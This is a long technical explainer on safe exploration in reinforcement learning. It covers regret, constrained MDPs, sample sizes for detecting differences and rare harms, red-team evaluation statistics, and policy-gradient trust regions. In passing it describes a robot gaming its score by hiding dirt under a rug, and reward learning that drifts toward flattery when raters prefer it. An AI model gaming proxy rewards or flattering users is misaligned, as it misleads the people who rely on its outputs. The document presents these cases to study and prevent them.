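# Safe exploration: how many trials a learning system can take when feedback is costly or noisy

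## What is a trial, what does it cost, and what counts as exploring safely?

Safe exploration is the part of reinforcement learning that deals with harm done while a system is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score called the reward, and changes its behaviour to increase later rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation. The policy's parameters are the d numbers in it that learning can change. A trial (also called an episode, rollout or trajectory) is one run of a policy that returns feedback. Rewards differ between runs of the same policy, and this variation is called noise.

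For example, an office building's cooling controller might have ten settings, such as the hour the chillers start and the fan speed, so d = 10. The controller runs one policy a day. Each evening the operator gets a score in points, which is higher when the building used less electricity for the cooling it needed. The weather and the number of people inside also affect the score, and this noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the noise follows a bell curve, a policy that averages 70 will score below 60 or above 80 on about one day in three. The warmest room should also stay at or below 26 °C. The installer's settings hold that room at about 24 °C, so the operator starts with a policy already known to be safe.

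Every morning, the controller can either run the best settings found so far (exploitation) or run settings that look worse on present evidence but whose result would add to that evidence (exploration). A controller that never explores keeps the installer's settings for good, even if much better ones exist, while one that always explores learns a great deal but never uses what it learns.

### What a trial costs

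Most obviously, a trial uses time or money. At one trial a day, a hundred trials take more than three months. Sometimes the scoring is the slow or expensive part. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot whose true objective is how happy a user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has hours to spend on every training run, so designers use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

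A trial can also use resources and still return poor information. Noise is the milder problem, because the operator can reduce it by repeating a trial and averaging the scores. Repetition can't correct the error that arises when the score measures something easier to measure than the true objective. For example, if the robot is scored on visible dirt and sweeps the dirt under a rug, the score is wrong in the same direction every time.

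Trials can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues give as examples a robot helicopter that flies into the ground and industrial control systems that could cause serious damage. A bad action in the physical world may destroy the system or leave it in a state it cannot get out of, whereas the worst outcome of a bad experiment in a video game is a lost score. Reducing one problem can also make another worse. For example, repeating a trial to average out the noise takes more days, and if the policy under test overheats the building, each repetition overheats it again.

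### Two ways to keep count

Sample complexity is the number of trials a method needs to come within a stated distance of the best policy. Regret is the total reward lost during learning, compared with using the best policy from the start. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) expresses both in terms of the gap Δₖ, the difference in average reward between the best policy and the policy run in trial k. Regret after T trials is the sum Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T. For sample complexity, the paper uses the standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") criterion, which counts the trials in which the gap is larger than a tolerance ε and requires this count to stay below a fixed bound with high probability.

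A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the building has only three candidate policies: the installer's, which averages 70 points, a better one that averages 72, and a poor one that averages 22. A cautious operator never leaves the installer's policy. Her regret grows by 2 points a day and reaches 200 after a hundred days, but if the tolerance is 1 point, she never finds a policy that meets it. A curious operator runs each policy for twenty days and then keeps the one with the highest average. By day 60 his regret is 20 × 2 + 20 × 50 = 1,040 points. If the averages came out in the right order, he has found the best policy in 60 trials and loses nothing from then on. The cautious operator's regret does not reach 1,040 until day 520.

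With a looser tolerance of 3 points, the cautious operator passes the PAC test from the first day with no mistakes, while her regret keeps growing forever. Dann and colleagues point out that this happens with real algorithms, since many PAC methods deliberately stop learning once they have a policy within the tolerance. They also prove that no method can guarantee, for every problem with two options and yes-or-no rewards, both an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of trials and a finite PAC bound at small tolerances. To keep regret low on every possible problem, a method must keep returning to each option in case the early scores were misleading, and every return to the worse option counts as another mistake. Both guarantees are possible if regret only has to be low with high probability. Their criterion, Uniform-PAC, bounds the number of mistakes at all tolerances at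 once, which implies a regret bound that holds with high probability.

Which measure of regret matters depends on whether bad choices do harm during the trials or only afterwards. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a medical trial with the testing of a face cream. Patients with a severe disease are being treated while the trial runs, so every wrong assignment hurts someone and total regret is the right measure. A cosmetics firm tests its formulas before it sells any, so only the quality of its final pick matters. They call the shortfall of that pick the simple regret, and they prove that the smaller the total regret a method guarantees during testing, the larger its simple regret must be afterwards. To shrink simple regret at the fastest rate, a method has to give every option a fixed share of the trials. To keep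 total regret lowest, it should try the inferior options only a number of times that grows logarithmically with the number of trials. These results apply to long runs, and Bubeck and colleagues found that over small or moderate numbers of trials, methods built for low total regret can also make the better final pick.

Neither count measures safety, so harm has to be measured separately. Regret adds up lost points, so one day that loses 50 counts the same as twenty-five days that lose 2 each. Dann and colleagues make this point about drug treatment, where a few severe complications and many minor side effects can produce the same total.

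### Where the term comes from

In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described dual control, in which a controller must steer a system with unknown characteristics as well as present knowledge allows, while also probing it to learn how to steer better later. In this framework, probing temporarily reduces performance. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end through every possible course of events, gives the ideal balance between steering and probing in principle. The computation is often far too large in practice, so engineers have relied on approximations since.

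*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) addresses the case in which exploration can damage the system. Exploration algorithms of the time had strong guarantees, but nearly all of these guarantees assumed ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. Informally, every mistake can eventually be corrected. This assumption fails for a helicopter that has crashed or a skier at the bottom of a valley with no lift. Moldovan and Abbeel instead allowed only policies under which the system, if called back at any time, could return to its starting state with at least a user-specified probability.

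Two features of this definition have held up well. First, it applies to whole policies, since safety cannot always be determined from a list of forbidden states. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a case in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do next. Second, it accounts for uncertainty about the environment instead of relying on a best guess. In another of their cases, a way back certainly exists, but the explorer cannot know beforehand which of two routes it is, so setting out is unsafe. Earlier proposals, including one by Hans and colleagues in 2008, judged safety from the best estimate and ignored its uncertainty. Under the stricter definition, deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general procedure is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a tighter condition that a computer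 can check, which keeps the safety guarantee but allows less exploration.

Amodei and colleagues brought the problem to a wider audience in 2016 by including it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They wrote that engineers usually avoid such accidents by hard-coding a response, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but they doubted it would work for an agent running a power grid. They also noted that cleverer exploration can be more dangerous than random exploration, because a system that pursues a bad plan consistently gets further with it.

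### Which policies have to be safe

Since then, "safe" has come to refer to several guarantees of very different strength. Researchers mostly state them in a constrained Markov decision process, a model in which a policy should earn as much expected reward as possible while keeping one or more other expected totals within set limits. The constraint margin is the distance to a limit, and it is negative when the policy breaks that limit. For example, if a cooling policy must keep the warmest room's average daily peak at or below 26 °C, an average of 24 °C gives a margin of 2 degrees and an average of 27 °C gives a margin of −1.

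The weakest guarantee covers only the policy produced at the end of learning. Many popular algorithms offer only this. They penalize breaking the limit, raising the penalty after violations and lowering it when the system is well within the limit. The system may cross the limit while the penalty is still adjusting, which does no damage if all the learning takes place in a simulator. But Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the standard guarantees for these methods apply to a policy drawn at random from all those tried during learning, and that the last one tried may not have converged.

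A second kind of guarantee does cover the training period, but it lets safe periods offset violations. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) drew attention to this loophole and called it cancellation of errors. Suppose the limit is 26 °C and the controller alternates daily between a policy that holds the warmest room at 24 °C and one that lets it reach 28 °C. The margins of +2 and −2 sum to zero, so the total violation is zero even though the building was too hot every second day. Müller and colleagues regard this as a practical problem as well as an accounting flaw, because price-adjusting algorithms do oscillate in this way.

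This can be fixed by adding up only the violations and giving no credit for the cool days. The total in the example is then 100 degree-days after a hundred days. Efroni and colleagues proved that algorithms which plan with linear programming can hold this stricter total to roughly the square root of the number of trials. They left open whether price-adjusting methods, which need less computation, could do something similar. Müller and colleagues showed that one such method can keep the total growing more slowly than the number of trials, at least in problems with a finite list of states and actions. This is progress, but the system still exceeds the limit while it learns. A total that grows with the square root might be 10 degree-days after 100 trials and 100 after 10,000, so the average violation per day falls tenfold but the sum keeps rising. Some analyses let the designer choose how strict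 to be. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives separate bounds for planning against a slightly loosened limit and a slightly tightened one. For the building, that would mean aiming at 26.5 °C or 25.5 °C.

A still stronger guarantee is that every main policy respects the limit, meaning each policy that the algorithm adopts as its current best on the way to the final one. This doesn't cover the slightly altered copies of the current policy that the controller may run on some days, with people in the building, to find out which way to move its ten settings. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, include these copies in their definition: an algorithm explores safely only if every policy it executes to collect data meets all the constraints. They study systems that learn from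 people's judgments, such as language models, where evaluators read the altered copies' responses too. This guarantee requires a starting policy that is already safe with some room to spare, which is why the installer's 2-degree margin matters. It holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the margins have to be estimated from noisy feedback.

The term "safe exploration" best fits this last sense, in which every executed policy counts. Looser guarantees are better named for what they bound.

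### Average harm and single catastrophes

Even the strictest of these guarantees allows individual days over the limit, because it constrains only each policy's average. A cooling policy that holds the warmest room at 22 °C on ninety-nine days and lets it reach 40 °C on the hundredth has an average peak of about 22.2 °C, almost 4 degrees below a 26 °C limit on the average. A definition of safe exploration therefore has to specify both which policies must be safe and whether a safe policy may ever exceed the limit on a single day.

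Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the usual safety constraints. The conventional one limits the expected total cost of a run. A stricter one keeps the total below a threshold in every run, with probability one. Another limits the cost of each step, also with probability one. Their example is a Mars rover, for which a single violation may end the mission, so limiting the average cost is not enough. Krause (2018), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise requires that a learner never choose an infeasible action, even though it observes the reward and the constraints only through noisy experiments. Because the learner doesn't know the constraints in advance, in practice it can meet this requirement only with high probability. Wachi and colleagues need further assumptions to guarantee even that, including an emergency stop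 that the system can use before a violation happens.

The usual measures of loss also fail when errors are irreversible. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, call such errors catastrophes and observe that almost all theory of sequential decisions excludes them, either by bounding the rewards or by assuming that the system can always reset or recover. Under those assumptions a learner can try everything, because later gains make up for early losses, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. Liaw and Plaut show that when losses have no lower bound and very unfamiliar situations turn up often enough, a method that always acts on its first trial can have infinite expected regret from that trial alone.

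Whether the cooling limit should restrict average temperatures or prevent even one catastrophic failure depends on what is in the rooms. An office that reaches 28 °C one afternoon is uncomfortable but recovers by the next morning, so the operator may only want to limit the average temperature or the number of hot days. If the same controller also cools a store of vaccines, one hot afternoon can permanently spoil the stock.

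## How many trials does it take to tell a better behaviour from a worse one?

In the cooling example, the curious operator tries each policy for twenty days. That is more than enough to reject the policy that averages 22 points, but too few days to reliably tell the policy that averages 72 from the installer's, which averages 70. With noise of 10 points a day, the better of those two has the higher average over twenty days only about 74% of the time.

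### Why half the difference takes four times the trials

Suppose the operator runs one policy for n days, and each day's luck is independent of the others. Each day's score has a standard deviation σ of 10 points, so its variance, σ², is 100. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n scores has a variance of nσ². The average is that sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves σ²/n. The typical error of the average is the square root of that, σ/√n, which is 2 points after 25 days and 1 point after 100.

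A comparison involves two averages with an error each, so the difference between them has a typical error of σ√(2/n). The operator must also decide how often she can afford to be wrong. A common standard is 5% significance with 80% power. Significance limits false alarms: if the two policies are equally good, she will wrongly declare a difference in only 5% of such experiments. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, Δ. On a bell curve, the first requirement means that she declares a difference only when the averages are at least 1.96 typical errors apart. The second means that Δ must lie another 0.84 typical errors beyond that threshold. So Δ has to equal 2.8 typical errors, and solving for n gives

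n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ².

For a 2-point gap this comes to 392 days per policy, or more than two years for both. A 1-point gap takes 1,568 days per policy, or more than eight years for both, and a 50-point gap takes one day per policy. A looser standard reduces these numbers, but they still scale with the inverse square of the gap. If the operator just keeps whichever policy has the higher average, and accepts a 5% risk of keeping the worse one, she needs 135 days of each for a 2-point gap and four times as many for a 1-point gap.

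Success rates follow the same law. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, warns that a difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be noise. Confirming a difference of that size at the standard above would take about 350 trials of each policy.

Since σ also enters as a square, halving the noise improves precision as much as quadrupling the trials. If two similar wings of the building could run the two policies on the same days, the weather would push both scores in the same direction and largely cancel out of the difference. With a correlation of 0.75 between the wings, 98 days would give the same precision as 392 days without it. Correlation between successive trials of one policy increases the number of trials needed. Fourteen days in one heatwave provide far less information than fourteen independent days, and *Physical AI* notes that robot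 trials can similarly share a setup or an operator.

### Choosing among many alternatives

Theorists usually ask for a policy within ε of the best of K policies, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to (K/ε²) log(1/δ). Doubling the number of policies doubles the trials, and halving ε quadruples them, but cutting the risk of error, δ, from 10% to 1% only doubles them. Even-Dar and colleagues found a method in 2002 that needs no more than this order of trials. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2004) that every method needs at least this order of trials on some problems.

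The proof treats the options as coins. One coin lands heads slightly more than half the time and all the others exactly half the time, so a correct method must choose the first coin. The same method must also be correct in a second problem, where one of the other coins is the best. Only flips of that coin can distinguish the two problems, and this takes on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/δ) flips. With fewer, the results from the two problems would be so similar that the method would choose the wrong coin in the second problem with a probability above δ. The same argument applies to each of the other coins, which gives the factor K. The constant in the proof is only about 1/400, so the result shows how the number of trials grows but can't be used to schedule them. The proof also assumes that a trial of one option gives no information about the others. Trials of neighbouring fan speeds do give information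 about each other, so the effect of adding parameters is a separate question.

The bound describes the hardest case, in which all the options are close together. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that an option clearly worse than the best costs only about 1/gap². Suppose the operator has ten policies: one averages 72 points, one 70 and the other eight 62. If she tests all ten until she can detect a 2-point difference, she needs 3,920 days. But a 10-point gap shows up in about 16 days, so she could drop the eight poor policies early and finish in roughly 2 × 392 + 8 × 16 = 912 days. (This is slightly optimistic, because checking the results along the way requires extra caution.)

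In *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, Jamieson and Nowak review methods for finding the best of several options. All of them keep a confidence interval around each option's average, which narrows as the option collects trials. Successive elimination runs every surviving option in turn and discards any whose upper limit falls below the leader's lower limit. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods always run the option with the highest upper limit. An option can have a high upper limit because it scores well or because it has had few trials, so a poor option is run at first and then hardly ever. A variant called LUCB runs both the current leader and its strongest challenger, and stops when their intervals no longer overlap.

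In simulations with six options, Jamieson and Nowak found that UCB and LUCB concentrated on the best one early, while elimination removed the others one at a time and gave little indication of which was best until late. UCB also spends many more trials on the leader than on the runner-up, so it is better suited to keeping regret low than to making a final choice between the two. One method that is optimal in theory, with the best known growth rate, barely beat equal testing because its constants were so large.

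The extra caution is necessary because a running average fluctuates by chance. An operator who checks the scores against a fixed 5% threshold every evening, and stops the first time they cross it, will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time. Jamieson and Nowak therefore use intervals wide enough to hold on all days at once. A proper sequential test still saves time on average, because it stops early when the difference is large. *Physical AI* describes one for robot policies that needs up to 32% fewer trials than equally accurate alternatives.

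None of these methods for reducing the number of trials takes safety into account. UCB in particular favours options with uncertain rewards, and if a cooling policy's reward is uncertain, how hot the rooms will get may be uncertain too.

### When the feedback is only "better" or "worse"

The operator might ask people in the building which of two days was more comfortable, much as developers of language models ask evaluators which of two answers is better. Each reply is a single bit. To turn the replies into scores, she needs a link function, which relates the share of votes to a difference in score. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, option A beats option B with probability

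p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Rearranged, the score difference is ln(p/(1 − p)). An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 73% share gives a difference of 1.

The observed share from n votes has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 0% and 100% the Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat, so a small error in the share becomes a large error in the score. The typical error of the score difference is 1/√(np(1 − p)). With a hundred votes it looks like this:

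| Share voting for A | Score difference | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.01 |

A near-unanimous vote shows which option is better, but gives only a rough estimate of how much better. If one more person out of the hundred votes against A in the last row, the estimate drops from 4.60 to 3.89. If all hundred agree, the formula gives an infinite difference. Measuring a score difference with the same precision takes about 25 times as many votes when 99% of voters prefer one option as when they are evenly split.

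When a vote is close, it takes many votes to tell which option is ahead. At the usual significance and power, distinguishing a true share of 80% from an even split takes about 20 votes, and distinguishing 55% takes about 780. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang prove a related result for a system that asks a person whether individual actions are good or bad. The number of questions their method needs grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the person's accuracy exceeds 50%. A person who is right 55% of the time therefore has to answer 36 times as many questions as one who is right 80% of the time.

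A one-bit judgement also contains less information than a score. Suppose a judge sees each policy's score for one day and reports only which was higher. With a true gap of 2 points and noise of 10, the better policy wins about 55.6% of these comparisons. The operator would need about 620 pairs of days to confirm the gap, compared with 392 if she had the scores.

### Harm too rare to appear in the trials

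The operator of the vaccine store needs to know how often a hot afternoon will spoil the stock. If the stock spoils with probability p on any day, the probability of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. After 300 clean days, the daily risk could still be 1%, or three or four spoiled batches a year. After 3,000 clean days, which is more than eight years, it could still be 0.1%, or about one batch every three years. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact requirements as 299 and 2,995 trials, and states that the trials must be independent and come from the conditions of actual use, so a clean winter puts no limit on the risk in July.

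Halving this bound takes only twice as many trials, because the operator has to rule out high failure rates rather than measure a difference. The rule applies only while no trial has failed. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% power, would take more than 11 billion miles. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion, about 19 times as many. The inverse-square law accounts for a factor of 16, and the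 rest comes from the higher death rate of the less improved fleet.

People would die during such a test. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 99 over the 11 billion miles needed to prove it. Using more cars would shorten the test but not reduce the number of deaths. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) points out that 10,000 vehicles could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, but with that many on the road, the technology would already be in wide use. The rate of less severe harm is easier to bound because such harm is more common. For reported injuries, the required failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles.

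The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run of harmless responses should shift the odds from a suspected harm rate towards half that rate. With 520 harmless responses, the size of one well-known test set, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 if the suspected rate is 1%, but only 1.3 if it is 0.1%. Kaur suggests looking for tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. In her hypothetical example, an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. One failed attack then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. Such an attack, if one exists, would greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but someone would still have to establish the two percentages.

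With a language model, unlike a building or a car, a developer can also compute how likely a given output was. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to measure how close each test query came to causing harm, even when the model's actual answer was harmless. The highest of these probabilities rise regularly as the number of queries grows, and after a suitable transformation they lie near a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it to forecast the risk from more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin for a safety decision, but 900 harmless answers alone could only have bounded the average rate of harmful answers at about 0.3%. The forecasts assume that later queries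 resemble the tested ones, which fails if attackers adapt.

A second shortcut is to make harm more common on purpose. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right probability on average, and it let them estimate risks near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain repetition needs. They also showed that one answer per question is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its single most likely response, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they drew 10,000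 responses to each.

The method is weakest for harm that the altered model rarely produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that when the altered model misses part of the harmful region, a few answers can receive enormous weights and make the estimate unstable. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods produce a faithful sample of a model's rare behaviour, using a small model and a billion labelled responses as the reference. No method was both efficient and faithful, including the steering technique that Angell and colleagues use. The efficient methods stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, and ordinary fine-tuning on real examples took about a million to catch up. These results are a reason to distrust Angell and colleagues' probability estimates for behaviour too rare to check by brute force,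 though they don't refute the estimates that the team checked that way.

### What repetition cannot correct

All these calculations assume that the scores are right on average. Suppose the building's electricity meter leaves out the office sockets. Under the new policy, staff plug in desk fans that use 3 points' worth of electricity, so the policy appears 2 points better than the installer's when it is really 1 point worse. The operator chooses the wrong policy about 74% of the time after twenty days of each, and 99.7% of the time after 392 days of each, because the extra trials average out more of the noise that sometimes led her to the right one.

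For a comparison with a bias of b points, the average squared error is b² + 2σ²/n. More trials shrink only the second term. With b = 3 and σ = 10, the two terms are equal after about 22 days of each policy. From then on the operator would gain more from metering the sockets than from running more days. Only a bias that differs between the policies distorts the comparison, because a bias that affects both equally cancels when she subtracts one average from the other.

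The driving statistics contain an error of this kind. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, but estimate that the true figure may be about 103 because many injuries go unreported. If a self-driving fleet recorded every injury and had a rate of 90, it would appear 17% worse than human drivers when it was actually 13% better, and a billion more miles would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Votes can have the same problem. Kong and Yang assume that the majority answer is correct, so if most users prefer flattery to accuracy, asking more of them only measures that preference more precisely.

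## How do policy gradients learn from noisy scores, and how do they limit each change?

The methods so far choose from a list of policies. A cooling controller with ten settings has no such list, because each setting can take any value in a range. A policy gradient method starts from a single policy, uses trials to estimate how the average reward changes with each parameter, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to increase that reward.

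### From scores to a direction

For this to work, the policy has to act partly at random. The controller might draw the chillers' start time each morning from a bell curve centred on 6:00. If earlier starts tend to score better, the method moves the centre earlier.

The mathematics takes a few lines. Let p(τ) be the probability of a run τ, meaning one whole sequence of situations and actions, and let R(τ) be its reward. The average reward is J = Σ p(τ)R(τ). Changing the parameters θ changes how likely each run is, but not what that run would score. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

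∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ).

This is an average over runs, so the operator can estimate it by running the policy and averaging. She needs no model of the building. The log-probability of a run is a sum of terms for the policy's choices and terms for the building's responses, and the building's terms don't depend on θ, so they vanish from the gradient. With N trials and a constant b, called the baseline, the estimate is

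ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The method then adds α × ĝ to the parameters, where α is the step size.

In a minimal example, action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.5, and a success scores 1. One parameter θ sets the probability of choosing A to 1/(1 + e^−θ), so θ = 0 gives even odds. At θ = 0, ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, a successful A therefore contributes +0.5 to the gradient estimate, a successful B −0.5, and a failure nothing. The average is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is the true gradient.

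Single trials return values twenty times the size of the gradient, so the estimate must average many of them. The variance of one trial is 0.25 × 0.55 − 0.025² ≈ 0.137. Reducing the standard error to half the gradient, 0.0125, requires 0.137/0.0125² ≈ 876 trials, and even then about one batch in fifty would give an estimate with the wrong sign.

### What a baseline does

Subtracting a baseline b of 0.55, the average reward, cuts the variance to about 0.061 and the number of trials to 392. Failures now affect the estimate too, since a failed A lowers the probability of choosing A. The average estimate stays the same because the subtracted term, b times ∇log π, averages to zero. The probabilities of all actions always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π is the gradient of the constant 1, which is zero. This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action taken.

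A baseline can save far more days when all the scores are high. If the cooling controller chose at even odds between the policies that average 72 and 70 points, with noise of 10, the same relative precision would take about 20,600 days without a baseline and 400 with a baseline of 71. Without a baseline, every day's score of 70 or so raises the probability of whatever the controller did that day, and only the small differences between these increases indicate which policy is better.

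The inverse-square law still holds with a baseline. In the two-action case, 392 trials include about 196 of each action, and comparing the two success rates after 196 trials each gives the same relative error.

### Long trials and timid exploration

In a long trial, many actions share one total score. Each of the H actions adds its own random term to the sum, and in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) derive a variance bound for REINFORCE that grows in proportion to H. Some of this noise is avoidable, because a decision at 15:00 can't have affected the temperature at 9:00. GPOMDP, a refinement from 2001, credits each reward only to the actions that came before it. Theorists usually also discount rewards by a factor γ per step, so only about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps count for much. With discounting, the variance bound for GPOMDP stops growing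 with the length of the trial. For γ = 0.99 and trials of 1,000 steps, the GPOMDP bound is a tenth of the REINFORCE bound.

The number of trials still depends heavily on their length. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) gives an upper bound for methods that explore by varying their actions. This bound grows with the fourth power of the trial length, H, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. It does not depend on the number of parameters, unlike the bound for methods that perturb the parameters themselves, which the next section covers.

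An operator who keeps the random variation small for safety, for example by drawing start times within five minutes of 6:00 instead of within twenty, needs more trials. Smaller variations have smaller effects on the score, while the noise stays the same. For a bell-curve policy, the variance bound in Papini and colleagues' paper is inversely proportional to the square of the spread, so halving the spread means four times as many trials for the same precision.

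Random variation in an agent's actions can fail to find any reward. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a row of 50 positions with a reward only at the far right, where two of the three available actions lead left. An agent that acts at random needs on the order of 10¹⁵ steps to get there. Until then, every estimate of the gradient is zero, which is close to the tiny true value but gives no direction for improving the policy.

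### Why a large step is risky

In reinforcement learning, the updated policy runs the next trials, so a bad update also worsens the data available to correct it. A bad update in ordinary supervised learning doesn't change the training data.

Suppose the learner in the two-action example uses batches of only 20 trials. Even with the baseline, about one batch in three gives a gradient estimate that points towards B. A small step towards B does little harm, but a large one might cut the probability of A to 5% and the success rate from 55% to 50.5%. Because the learner would then rarely try A, it would need about 2,100 trials instead of 392 to estimate the gradient with the same relative precision as before.

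Small steps make this less likely but don't rule it out. In another of Kakade and Langford's examples, the learner follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Improving its behaviour in one state reduces the share of time it spends in a second, more valuable state from 20% to as little as one part in ten million. The average reward stays nearly flat for a very long time.

### Mixing in a little of the new policy

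Kakade and Langford asked how large a change can be before it might reduce performance. Their method, conservative policy iteration, first finds a policy that usually picks the action with the best estimated outcome. Adopting this policy outright is risky because it may pick actions whose values were overestimated. Performance can fall by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the estimated values, which is 198 times the error for a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The method therefore uses the new policy for only a small share m of decisions, chosen at random, and keeps the old one for the rest.

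To bound the result, they use the advantage of an action, which is how much better the expected outcome is if the system takes that action now and follows the old policy afterwards. Let Ā be the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the situations that the old policy visits, and let R_max be the largest possible reward per step. The improvement is then at least

m/(1 − γ) × (Ā − 2mR_max/(1 − γ)).

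The expected gain grows in proportion to m and the penalty in proportion to m². The penalty accounts for situations that the mixed policy reaches but the old one did not, which Ā does not measure. The best choice, m = (1 − γ)Ā/(4R_max), guarantees an improvement of Ā²/(8R_max). For γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and Ā = 0.1, the new policy should make one decision in 4,000, which guarantees a gain of 0.00125 in the average reward per step.

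The method also assumes that the learner can restart from situations spread widely over the problem, and the improvement it guarantees is in performance from those starting points. Restarting is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a physical system, the same difficulty Moldovan and Abbeel raised about irreversible mistakes.

### Trust regions

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended this result from mixtures to any pair of policies that act partly at random. They measure the distance between two policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a given situation, this is the average, over the actions the old policy takes, of the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. Their bound is

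J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × KL_max, with C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)².

L(new) is the new policy's predicted performance, assuming it visits the same situations as the old one. KL_max is the largest divergence between the two policies in any situation, and A_max is the largest advantage in size, positive or negative, of any action. If the new policy's predicted gain exceeds the penalty, it will actually perform at least as well as the old one.

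One of their proofs shows where the penalty comes from. If both policies run side by side and choose the same action whenever possible, the prediction correctly accounts for their first disagreement, because until then both have been in the same situations. Errors come only from runs in which the policies disagree at least twice. If the chance of disagreeing at any step is at most x, the error is of order x², so it shrinks faster than the gain as the policy change gets smaller.

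The constant C is very large, at 39,600 for γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in every situation, and one action is always better by as much as A_max allows. Even in this ideal case, the bound guarantees an improvement only while the probability of the better action stays below about 50.25%.

Schulman and colleagues write that steps this small would be impractical. Their working algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a trust region, a fixed limit on the divergence per update. They set the limit to 0.01 in all their experiments, which in the two-action case allows an action's probability to move from 50% to 57%. The limit applies to the average divergence over the situations visited, because enforcing it in every situation is too hard to compute. Their analysis leaves out errors in the estimated advantages.

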